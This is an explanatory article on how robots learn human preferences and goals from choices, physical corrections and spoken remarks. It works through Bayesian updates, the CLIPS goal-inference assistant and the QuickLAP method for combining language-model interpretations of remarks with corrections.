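# Combining human-preference models and language models to steer robots

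## What does a robot need to know about what people want?

In robotics, preference learning is the study of how a robot can find out how a particular person wants a task done. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and the quickest path runs over a laptop. Some people would hate that, some wouldn't mind as long as the coffee arrives hot, and some would worry more about a full cup passing close to their face. The engineer who programs the arm can't know who will use it, so the robot has to learn that person's preferences on the spot, from a push on the arm, a choice between two paths, or a remark such as "mind the laptop".

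Researchers have had workable statistical methods for handling pushes and choices for years. Remarks are harder because the system has to connect ordinary sentences to the numbers in the robot's program. One way to do this is with a language model (LM), which is trained on text and can generate text and assign it probabilities. Several recent systems therefore combine a probabilistic model of what the person wants with an LM that interprets what the person says.

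### From preferences to numbers

A robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of its behaviour, such as one trip of the cup across the table. A *feature* is a measurable property of that behaviour. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a coffee scene of this kind with four features that matter: the gripper's horizontal distance from the laptop, its horizontal distance from a person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. They also added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker that the robot should learn to ignore.

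A *reward function* turns the features into a single score, which the robot tries to make as high as possible. Most of the work in this area uses a linear one. Each feature has a *preference weight*, a number for how much the feature counts, and in which direction, for a given person. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and sums over all the steps of the trajectory:

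R(trajectory) = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₖΦₖ

where Φ₁ is the total of feature 1 along the trajectory, Φ₂ the total of feature 2, and so on.

Suppose the robot measures its distance from the laptop at three points. On the direct path the distances are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, which makes 1.4. On a detour they are 0.8 each time, which makes 2.4. For a person whose weight on laptop distance is 2, the direct path scores 2.8 and the detour 4.8. For a person whose weight is 0, both paths score 0 and the robot may as well take the quicker one. (To compare results across tasks, researchers can rescale the true reward so that 0 is the worst behaviour available and 1 the best. That is *normalized reward*.)

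The linear form is a big simplification. Someone might only worry when the cup is within a hand's breadth of the laptop. Beyond that, another metre of distance makes no difference to them, but a positive weight on raw distance still rewards it. A designer can fix this with a better feature, such as distance up to some cap, but has to think of it first. Even so, *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear form for a simulated car, with features such as speed and proximity to obstacles, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for several kinds of human feedback at once. If the features are right, the robot only needs to know a short list of weights for each person.

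### Learning from one choice

People can look at two paths and pick one, but they can't report that they give laptop distance a weight of 2. A question that asks for such a choice is a *preference query*. To learn from the answer, the robot needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on their weights.

The simplest assumption is that people always pick the option with the higher reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out that a perfectly rational choice acts as a hard constraint on the reward function. A single mistake would therefore rule out the true reward function permanently. Roboticists mostly use the *noisily rational model* instead (also known as Boltzmann-rational), in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliable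 the person is. When β is 0, the person picks at random, and when β is very large, they hardly ever make a mistake. Psychologists and economists use the same formula. Jeon and colleagues also derive it by assuming that a person's choices are nearly the best on average. Of all the ways such a person might choose, the formula adds the least further structure.

With two options the formula becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, and only the difference in reward matters:

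P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [R(A) − R(B)]))

Any feature with the same value on both paths drops out of the comparison. We can't learn β and the overall size of the weights separately, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The example below therefore sets β to 1.

The robot uses *Bayes' rule* to update its estimate of what the person wants. It starts with a *prior*, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis about what the person wants before the new evidence. For each hypothesis, it computes a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed words, actions or answers if that hypothesis were true. It multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*, its probabilities after the evidence.

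Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the coffee drinker. The weight on laptop distance is 2 under the "careful" hypothesis and 0 under the "indifferent" one. The robot initially gives each a probability of 0.5. It offers the direct path and a detour that is one unit farther from the laptop in total, and the person picks the detour. A careful person would choose the detour with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and an indifferent person would choose it with probability 0.5. The posterior probability of "careful" is then 0.88 × 0.5 divided by (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5), which is 0.64.

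After the choice, the odds that the person was careful were 1.76 to 1. The person then adds, "mind the laptop". If a careful person is ten times as likely to say this as an indifferent one, the odds rise to 17.6 to 1, a probability of about 0.95. All of these numbers are invented, and the factor of ten is the most arbitrary.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the choice | Posterior after the choice | Relative likelihood of the remark | Posterior after the remark |
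|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (weight 2) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Indifferent (weight 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.05 |

The choice changed the robot's estimate rather little, and a more dramatic detour wouldn't have helped much. An indifferent person picks the detour half the time, however far it swings from the laptop, so one such choice can never raise the probability of "careful" above two thirds. Picking the direct path would have been more informative, lowering that probability to 0.19. The remark shifted the estimate about as much as four more identical choices would have. That comparison assumes the remark and the choice are independent evidence, given what the person wants. If the person is merely explaining the choice they just made, multiplying the two likelihoods counts some of the evidence twice.

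To act on its belief, the robot can plan for the average reward across the hypotheses. With a linear reward, this means planning with the average weight, which was 1.0 at the start, 1.3 after the choice and 1.9 after the remark. So the robot starts to keep farther from the laptop well before it is sure which hypothesis is right.

Real systems have several weights, each of which can take any value, so the exact sum over hypotheses is usually impractical to compute. Merker and colleagues instead use a large sample of plausible weight vectors. Keeping only the most probable set of weights takes less computation and is fast enough to run while the arm is moving, but it discards the record of how uncertain those weights are.

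### Reward learning before language models

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to be aimed at earning that reward. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns a policy that earns a lot of reward.) In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* pointed out that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that remains today. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell proposed a heuristic for choosing among the candidates, which was to prefer the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

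Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can partly avoid the problem. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but its policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under that unknown reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, two trajectories with the same feature totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so matching the expert's totals is enough for the task at hand. But a robot that matches the totals without learning the right reward may behave badly when the table is laid differently.

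Demonstrations ask a lot of people, and someone at a kitchen table is likelier to give the arm a shove. Robots traditionally treated a shove as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm yields like a spring and then goes back to its planned path, so the person has to keep shoving. In 2017 Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed that the robot should treat a *physical correction*, a push or other intervention by which a person changes what the robot is doing, as evidence that its reward function is wrong. Their program first extends the push smoothly into the whole path that the person presumably had in mind. It then compares the feature totals of the two paths and shifts the weights:

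new weight = old weight + α × (total on the corrected path − total on the robot's path)

The constant α sets the size of the step. If the old weight on laptop distance is 0, α is 0.5, and the push turns the direct path into the detour, the total rises from 1.4 to 2.4, so the weight rises from 0 to 0.5. The robot replans at once and continues. Bajcsy and colleagues derived this rule as an approximation to Bayes' rule that assumes people are noisily rational and has the robot keep only the most probable weights.

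They tested it on a real arm with ten participants from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup and began each task with a fault: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. With the learning robot, participants pushed less hard and for less time than with impedance control, and the robot's paths came closer to the desired ones. They rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for impedance control, but did not find it any easier to predict. These results are limited because the experimenters chose the desired path and showed it to participants beforehand. The study therefore tested whether people can convey a given preference, not whether the robot can discover one of their own. The robot also had only two features to consider, its velocity and the one it had got wrong.

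With more features, the robot starts to learn things from pushes that nobody meant to teach it. A person who pushes a seven-jointed arm away from the laptop will probably also tilt the cup a little, and the update rule treats the tilt as a preference too. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. They fix it by updating only the feature that best matches the correction, which works as long as the person meant to correct just one feature and the program picks the right one.

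Robots can also learn what people want from comparisons. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) addressed behaviour that is hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of an arm with many joints, and even harder to score with a number. Its system generated pairs of trajectories for a simulated car and asked people which they preferred. It chose each pair so that the answer would rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward weights as possible. In simulation, it converged on the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose or construct their questions this way. The paper also includes a user study.

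All of this work relied on features that someone had written down in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead used a neural network to compute the reward directly from the robot's observations and actions. The researchers trained the network to give high Bradley-Terry probabilities to the answers people gave. The loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to it, so it is 0.13 for a probability of 0.88 and 2.1 for a probability of 0.12. Reinforcement learning then trained a policy on the learned reward, a combination called *preference-based reinforcement learning*. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 comparisons of clips one to two seconds long performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated hopping robot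 to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They made those 900 comparisons themselves, though, and each result with human answers on the eight tasks comes from a single training run.

They also had to adjust the noisily rational model, which predicts that errors become extremely rare as the gap between the options grows. Real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the gap is large, so they set a one-in-ten chance that any answer is random. In the coffee example, suppose the detour is five units farther from the laptop and a careful person picks the direct path by mistake. The plain model would cut the probability of "careful" from 0.5 to about 0.0001. With the allowance for random answers, it falls to 0.09, and a few more answers can raise it again.

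Without features, a robot needs hundreds of comparisons to learn one behaviour, far more than a person at a table will put up with. There is also no obvious way to connect the remark "mind the laptop" to a network that has no feature named "laptop distance".

### What pushes and words each leave out

Jeon and colleagues combined these kinds of feedback in one scheme. It treats a demonstration, a comparison, a push, or even switching the robot off as a noisily rational choice from a set of options, each of which stands for a trajectory. A person who switches the robot off has preferred "what it has done so far, then standing still" to whatever it was about to do. An instruction stands for all the trajectories that satisfy it, and its reward is their average reward. But the scheme doesn't specify how to determine which trajectories satisfy an instruction such as "mind the laptop".

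Finding out would be worth the trouble, because the two kinds of evidence fail in different places. Comparisons and pushes are grounded in particular motions in a particular room, but they are ambiguous. Suppose that the detour is one unit farther from both the laptop and the person's face. A weight of 2 on the laptop and a weight of 2 on the face both give the choice a probability of 0.88, so the robot still gives the two explanations even odds, however many times it asks the same question. Abi Nader and colleagues describe the same problem in driving. A driver who nudges the wheel near a construction zone may want to avoid the cones or just to change lanes, and a few words would settle which.

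Spoken instructions can explain what a person cares about, but they are vague about how much. "Mind the laptop" fits a weight of 2 or 5 on distance from the laptop about equally well, and the difference matters when keeping farther away takes more time. Suppose each second of delay reduces the reward by one unit, and a detour adds one unit of distance but takes three extra seconds. A person with weight 2 would take the detour with probability 0.27, and a person with weight 5 with probability 0.88. If the robot initially considers the two weights equally likely, seeing the person take the detour raises its probability for weight 5 from 0.5 to 0.77, which repeating the instruction would not do.

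Corrections in language can also be faster than comparisons. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview of his group's research, Bıyık notes that each comparison gives only a little information, so people may have to answer a great many. In his group's experiments, learning from spoken-style corrections took little more than half as long as learning from comparisons, partly because the person had to watch one trajectory instead of two. The robot can also learn from what a person chooses to mention. If someone asks for larger slices of künefe, a pastry soaked in syrup, and doesn't mention the syrup, the syrup is probably fine.

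### Jobs for a language model

The most direct use of a language model is to supply the invented factor of ten. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that constructs a plan for each goal the person might have and uses a language model to score how likely the person's words would be under each plan. The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to combine those scores, as likelihoods, with the likelihoods of the person's actions. The result is only as good as the scores, so it depends on their *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement turns out right.

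A language model can also select features. Abi Nader and colleagues consider it infeasible to model directly how people come up with free-form sentences, so their system calls a language model twice. The first call identifies which features a remark concerns. The second proposes how much to change each of those features' weights, with a confidence attached, and the program combines the proposal with the evidence from the push. Merker and colleagues use a language model before the person has said anything. It estimates from the task description how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, so that the robot doesn't infer a preference about the apple from a few demonstrations that happened to pass near it.

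That filtering also helps the robot ask better questions. The aim is to ask about an *underspecified feature*, one that matters to the person but that their teaching has left unclear. The usual measure of a question is its *information gain*, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty, measured in bits. The opening question about the coffee had an information gain of only about 0.13 bits, while a full answer to "careful or indifferent?" would provide 1 bit. Merker and colleagues use the language model's estimates to avoid questions about apples, and the robot tells the person which features to attend to when answering.

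A more ambitious use is to have the language model write the reward itself, as code that computes a score from the positions of the cup, the laptop and the person. The designer then doesn't have to list the features beforehand. But if the model misinterprets the person's words, the error becomes part of the robot's goal unless someone checks the code or the robot's behaviour.

Finally, a pretrained model can replace the person and rate or compare the robot's behaviour against a written description of the task. This is often a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Its ratings or comparisons can then be used to train a policy, including a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs actions. Bıyık says the models that do the judging are weakened by being trained mainly on videos of people, because they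 have to generalize from human hands to robot arms.

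## How can a robot infer a goal from words and actions together?

A person laying a table puts out three plates and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request identifies the items and the plates suggest how many, so the robot needs both to guess that the person wants three forks and three knives. The robot has to infer which of several end states the person wants, not how much they care about each feature. The example comes from tests of cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), the assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built for this problem.

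Researchers describe such situations as *assistance games*, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and share a goal that only the human knows. The robot does well only if the human's actual goal is achieved, so it has to find out what that goal is. An exact solution must specify strategies for both the human and the robot, because how the human should hint depends on how the robot interprets hints, and vice versa. Finding such a solution is intractable in general, and the solution may assume more strategic skill than people have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore fix a model of how the human behaves, so the robot only has to solve a planning problem with a hidden goal.

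*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy. A step to the left is strong evidence about the goal if the person always takes the shortest path, but weak evidence if they tend to wander.

### From a goal to a sentence

CLIPS models the human as a cooperative planner, who works out a plan for both parties, carries out their own part and expects the robot to do the rest. This avoids a regress in which each party reasons about the other's reasoning. The main test environment is a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems. The human wants one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys and open doors, but it can't pick up gems.

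The model has five steps, from the goal to what the robot sees and hears:

1. **Goal.** The human has one of the possible goals. The prior is uniform, so each gem starts at 0.25.
2. **Joint plan.** A planning program estimates, for each goal, what it would cost to reach it after any given move by the human or the robot.
3. **Actions.** The human is noisily rational, and the reward of a move is minus its estimated cost. The program doesn't know how reliable the human is (β), so it averages over 33 values between 1/8 and 32.
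4. **Command.** If the human speaks, the model runs the joint plan forward, keeps the actions worth mentioning (such as picking up a key or unlocking a door), and draws a few of them at random, at most three in the maze. The result is a formal command, such as "robot hands human a key, where the key is red".
5. **Utterance.** A language model scores how likely the human's actual words are as a rendering of that command. Its prompt contains 18 examples of commands paired with English sentences.

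Because requests summarise plans, CLIPS can interpret them *pragmatically*, by considering what the speaker is trying to do. In one maze, the human asks for "the red key" when there are three. A literal listener could choose any of them, but only some fit a sensible plan, and CLIPS picks the one the human needs to reach the yellow gem. In another maze, the human asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, so the robot fetches both.

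Earlier systems treated words as evidence about goals and rewards. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), one artificial agent, the teacher, tells another, the learner, which two of three blocks to put together. The blocks are red, plain blue and striped blue, so "put red next to blue" fits two of the three goals. The learner infers the goal by applying Bayes' rule to the instruction alone. In experiments without human participants, training went faster when the teacher chose only instructions that fit a single goal, and also when the learner adjusted its use of language after misunderstandings.

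*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers and colleagues, 2021) used human teachers, who could say whatever they liked. Its method estimates the sentiment a remark expresses towards each feature of the task and infers a reward function from that. This suits praise and complaints better than CLIPS, which is designed for requests. But the method has no joint plan it could use to work out which of three red keys someone means.

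### Working backwards to the goal

*Inverse planning* means inferring a goal by asking which plans would have produced the observed behaviour. CLIPS runs the five steps in reverse with Bayes' rule:

P(goal, plan | evidence) ∝ P(goal, plan) × ∏ₜ P(wordsₜ | plan) × P(human's actionₜ | plan)

The symbol ∏ₜ means that the program multiplies the terms for every time step. Both likelihoods also depend on the state of the maze at that step. To get the probability of the words, the program sums over all the commands that could lie behind them:

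P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

Suppose a human wants one of three gems, and each is equally likely to be the goal. Gem A is straight ahead, behind a red door. Gem B is off to one side, behind a blue door. Gem C is back the way the human came, behind another red door. The human takes a few steps forward and says, "Can you pass me the red key?"

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the actions | Likelihood of the words | Product | Posterior |
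|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem A | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.82 |
| Gem B | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Gem C | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.14 |

Gem A would have a probability of only 0.6 based on the steps alone, and would tie with C at 0.48 based on the words alone. The request nearly rules out B, and the direction of travel favors A over C.

The posterior depends only on the ratios between the likelihoods. A language model may give a sentence a probability of one in a million, but if all three likelihoods in the column shrink by the same factor, the posterior stays the same. An error in the ratios does change it. If the model had also scored the request at 0.2 for gem B, B's posterior probability would have been 0.3.

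In CLIPS the planner supplies the action likelihoods, and the language model scores only the words. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a variant in which a language model approximates the action likelihoods too.

### Why the robot's own actions don't count

The plan covers both parties, so it also predicts what the robot will do. But the robot's actions carry no information about the human's plan, because the robot chose them without knowing that plan. Earlier work on cooperative inference nonetheless multiplied in the likelihood of these actions.

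Suppose the robot has been standing still while it waits for evidence. Standing still has a probability of 0.1 under the plans for gems A and C, in which the robot fetches a red key, and 0.9 under the plan for gem B, which the human can reach without help. If the robot counted one idle turn as evidence, the probability of B would rise from 0.04 to 0.28. After two idle turns it would be 0.78, and the robot would conclude that the human doesn't need its help only because it hadn't helped yet.

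CLIPS prevents this with the *do-operator*, a notation from the study of causation. Writing do(robot's actions) in the evidence marks those actions as interventions by the robot rather than results of the human's plan. In practice, the program leaves their likelihood out of the product but still accounts for their effects, since a door the robot has opened changes what a sensible human does next. An outside observer watching two people cooperate, however, can use both people's actions as evidence.

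### Acting before the goal is clear

The robot could commit to the most likely goal, but CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

best action = the action that minimises Σ P(goal, plan | evidence) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

In one of the mazes, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 3 leads to both of the likely goals, the blue gem and the green gem. Door 2 gives a more efficient route to the blue gem, the likelier of the two, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. Suppose the probabilities are 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for green. Suppose also that reaching the blue gem through door 2 takes 8 steps, reaching either gem through door 3 takes 10, and leaving the human stranded counts as 50. The expected number of steps is then 22 for door 2 and 10 for door 3, so the robot opens door 3. With these invented step counts, door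 2 would be the better choice only if the probability of green fell below about 5%.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the expected-cost rule with one that draws a goal at random from the posterior and follows the plan for it. In the two-door maze, the random rule opened door 2 about 66% of the time. Across all the mazes, its plans were 9% longer. The random rule did better in one maze, where the human had moved inefficiently and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. There, the expected-cost rule confidently chose the wrong action, while the random rule sometimes chose the right one by chance. Averaging over goals protects the human when the posterior correctly reflects uncertainty about the goal, but it can't help when the posterior is wrong.

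### Tests in mazes and kitchens

The researchers wrote 30 maze problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the human might be setting a table, preparing food or putting out drinks. Each maze had four possible goals, and each household problem had six or twelve. The problems varied in how ambiguous the request was, whether it mentioned both parties' actions, and how much uncertainty remained after it.

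| Method | Probability on the true goal, mazes | Probability on the true goal, household | Plan length relative to CLIPS, mazes | Plan length relative to CLIPS, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

No method could score perfectly, because some problems leave several goals possible. Guessing would score 0.25 in the mazes, so actions alone added very little. Literal listeners, which used a language model to work out the command but ignored the human's goal, produced plans in the mazes about 1.5 times as long as those of CLIPS.

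One hundred people recruited online in the United States each judged 15 maze problems, which gave 50 ratings per problem. They saw the human's moves and the request, ticked the gems they thought were likely goals, and said which keys or doors the robot should deal with. The goal probabilities from CLIPS had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.85 for the median participant. On average, people gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, a little less than CLIPS did. There were no human ratings for the household problems, where CLIPS was also less accurate.

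These results depend partly on when the robot stopped learning. In the main tests, CLIPS stopped updating its posterior after the request, to match what the raters had seen. When updating continued as the human acted, the actions-only version improved. Its plans in the mazes were 1.15 times as long as those of standard CLIPS, down from 1.68, and in the household they were only 1.03 times as long. With continued updating, CLIPS's own household plans were 1.12 times as long as the standard version's, mainly because in one problem the robot and the simulated human got stuck waiting for each other. So the words seem to help mainly by letting the robot assist early. If it has time to watch first, it can learn much of the same thing from what the person does.

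### Do newer models still need the planner?

The comparison with a general-purpose model, GPT-4V, is out of date. Given a picture of the maze and the request, GPT-4V assigned a probability of only 0.29 to the true goal, and it often misidentified which gems were behind which doors.

By 2025 a reasoning model could do about as well as a Bayesian program on a similar test. Three of the CLIPS researchers worked on *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025). In its system, LIRAS, a small vision-language model reads the rules and the picture and writes a formal model of the game, and a Bayesian program then does the inverse planning. On two-player mazes its answers had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgements. OpenAI's o3, answering directly, reached 0.81, and GPT-4o reached 0.36. (These mazes are a different set from those in the CLIPS tests,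 so the 0.93 isn't comparable.)

The planner was still useful when the rules were unusual. In a single-player version where a key could open any number of doors, LIRAS scored 0.75 and o3 scored 0.52. The planner also made a small model much more capable. When Ying and colleagues kept the formal model of the two-player game but had the same small model, rather than the planner, guess the goals from it, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.53.

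In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models a formal description of a task, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions, but no speech. They compared the models with a classical program that counts how many of the unavoidable steps towards each goal have happened. As the share of visible actions rose from 10% to 100%, accuracy rose from 45% to 99% for the classical program, from 47% to 79% for GPT-5.4, and from 67% to 97% for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. GPT-4o barely improved overall, starting at 44%, falling to 32% when 30% of the actions were visible, and ending at 45%.

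The small model's early lead is partly an artefact of the scoring, which accepts ties. With 10% of the actions visible, it ranked an average of 4.9 goals joint first, compared with 1.3 for the classical program. GPT-5.4 may also have done less reasoning. The prompt required scores before any written explanation, and GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 tokens per problem, while GPT-OSS-20B produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000.

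Inferring goals from real video is much harder. *WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a video of someone handling objects on a table and an instruction, then checks whether the model's plan would achieve what the person meant. On instructions with ambiguous references, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans succeeded 43.1% of the time and GPT-5.4's 20.4%, compared with 96.7% for people. When the person conveyed the task by gesture, neither model succeeded more than 21% of the time, though the models may have missed some gestures because they saw only one frame per second. When a robot policy carried out Gemini's plans in simulation, it completed 16.3% of the tasks across the whole benchmark.

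These figures are for models available in the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But even with a model that inferred goals perfectly, a robot would need something like the expected-cost rule. In the two-door maze, a model that picks the blue gem as the most likely goal is correct, but a robot that acts on that answer alone opens the wrong door.

### Unlisted goals, real partners and questions

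CLIPS considers every possible goal and every command the speaker might have meant. That is feasible with four gems or twelve table settings, but not with everything a person might cook. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest sampling methods that limit computation to likely hypotheses, with a language model proposing commands.

Later systems have language models propose the goals as well. BALI, from *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), helps a robot cook with a partner who says something vague, such as "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast", and starts fetching ingredients. A language model updates a list of possible dishes and rates how well each fits the words and actions so far. The robot then plans a few steps ahead, choosing actions that suit the plausible dishes. In 967 simulated sessions,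 its first guess was right 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the 56.7% of a system that used dialogue alone. But it took 4.9 unnecessary steps per session, compared with 13.4 for the dialogue-only system. One likely reason is that the right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the other system, and it chose actions useful for several dishes at once.

This openness has drawbacks. The language model rates how well each goal fits, but these ratings are not likelihoods from an explicit model of how people plan and speak. And if the language model never generates the right dish as a candidate, no amount of evidence will raise that dish's probability.

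The simulated partner is a more serious weakness. In the CLIPS tests, the human who received the help was a program, similar to the cooperative planner that CLIPS assumes. It followed a plan to the true goal and stopped cooperating only when the robot seemed ten times more likely to be acting at random than to be helping. *AssistanceZero* (2025) cites CLIPS among systems whose human models can differ significantly from how real people behave. In the mazes, CLIPS does allow for people who would rather leave more of the work to the robot. Its agreement with human raters also suggests that people interpret these scenes much as CLIPS does, but the raters were only watching a game. The tests don't show that a person who needs a key would move and speak as the model predicts, or would put up with the robot's mistakes. Ghose and colleagues did test BALI on a real robot arm, but in only three trials,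 with members of their own research group, and the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step.

Finally, CLIPS can't ask which red key the human means. Its expected-cost rule ignores the value of the information an action would bring, so even a robot that could speak would have no reason to ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose planning over the robot's own future beliefs, so that it can ask a question when the answer would improve its later actions.

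Zhi-Xuan is also a co-author of *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which implements a one-step version of this. A language model proposes a few things the user might want, and the assistant asks a question only when the expected improvement in its next action outweighs the burden of asking. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant uses a language model to rate in words how well each hypothesis fits the conversation, because raw text probabilities, which CLIPS uses, often shift with typos and length. The assistant's model of the user also differed from the model that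 generated the answers, which makes the test fairer than if the two had matched. The users were still language models, and the researchers name trials with real people as an important next step.

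## How does a remark change what a physical correction means?

A semi-autonomous car is heading too close to a traffic cone, so the driver turns the wheel. This moves the car away from the cone but also off the centre of its lane. The update rule that Bajcsy and colleagues derived for pushes on a robot arm shifts each feature's weight in proportion to how much the correction changed that feature. A car using this rule would correctly learn that the driver wants more distance from cones, but it would also wrongly learn that the driver cares less about staying centred. It would then keep to its lane less carefully even on roads with no cones.

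Suppose higher feature values mean better driving, and the correction raises the total for cone distance by 0.5 and lowers the total for lane alignment by 0.5. With a step size of 1, the cone weight rises by 0.5 and the lane weight falls by 0.5. The driver may then need a second correction to undo part of the first.

Losey and colleagues measured how much extra correction this unintended learning causes. In one simulation, a person wanted a robot to carry a cup closer to the table, but tended to pull it towards their body while pushing it down. They had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most.

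The researchers then compared the two rules on a real arm with 12 people. When the robot started out wrong about both the cup's angle and its height, the one-feature rule learned a more accurate reward. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at fixing the height. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but people didn't push significantly less, or for significantly less time.

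The one-feature rule chooses between changes by their size. In the cone example, the two changes are equally large, so size doesn't indicate which one the driver meant.

### What the language model adds

QuickLAP (Quick Language-Action Preference learning) is a method for learning from a correction and a remark made at the same time. Abi Nader and colleagues presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026. A language model estimates how much the driver wants each weight to change, and the program treats that estimate as a noisy measurement of the change the driver actually wants.

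The first of the program's two calls to the language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) produces an *attention mask*, with a 1 for each feature the remark concerns and a 0 for the others. The prompt contains the remark, the amount by which the correction changed each feature, and a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if it changed a lot. For "slow down near schools", the mask should include speed and leave out lane position.

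The second call produces a *proposed shift* in each weight and a confidence between 0 and 1 that reflects how precisely the remark specifies that shift. If the driver steers away from a cone and a puddle and says "Stay away!", the mask may include both features, with moderate confidence and small shifts. If the driver instead says "Stay away from cones", the mask should include only the cone, with high confidence and a larger shift.

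Both prompts give the language model the feature changes along with the driver's words, and the second also lists the current weights, already updated from the correction. This helps the model interpret vague remarks, but it also makes the proposed shift depend on the correction.

The program also caps each proposed shift at five times the size of the change in that feature, to keep the learning stable. As a result, a remark can't alter the weight of a feature that the correction left unchanged. A driver who steers around a cone and adds "watch out for puddles" will teach the car nothing about puddles if the correction didn't change the car's distance from a puddle.

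### Deriving the update

QuickLAP multiplies three factors to get the posterior:

P(weights | correction, remark) ∝ P(correction | weights) × P(remark | weights) × P(weights)

It treats the features separately, so we can follow one weight at a time. Let δ be the unknown change in that weight, and let ΔΦ be the feature difference, which is the feature's total on the corrected path minus its total on the robot's path. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

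1. **The correction** adds δ × ΔΦ. This comes from the noisily rational model. QuickLAP's version also includes a penalty for the effort of correcting, but the penalty doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out.
2. **The remark** adds −(μ − δ)² / 2σ². Here μ is the proposed shift, which the program treats as the true change plus bell-curve noise. The variance σ² is small when the language model's confidence is high.
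3. **The prior** adds −Λδ² / 2, because the weight is probably close to its current value. The *precision* Λ is 1 divided by the prior variance, so a high precision holds the weight in place. The attention mask sets Λ low for the features that the remark concerns and very high for the rest.

The full expression is then:

log P = δΔΦ − Λδ²/2 − (μ − δ)²/2σ² + constant

The most probable δ is where the slope of this expression is zero:

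ΔΦ − Λδ + (μ − δ)/σ² = 0

Multiplying by σ² and collecting the terms in δ gives the update rule:

δ = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

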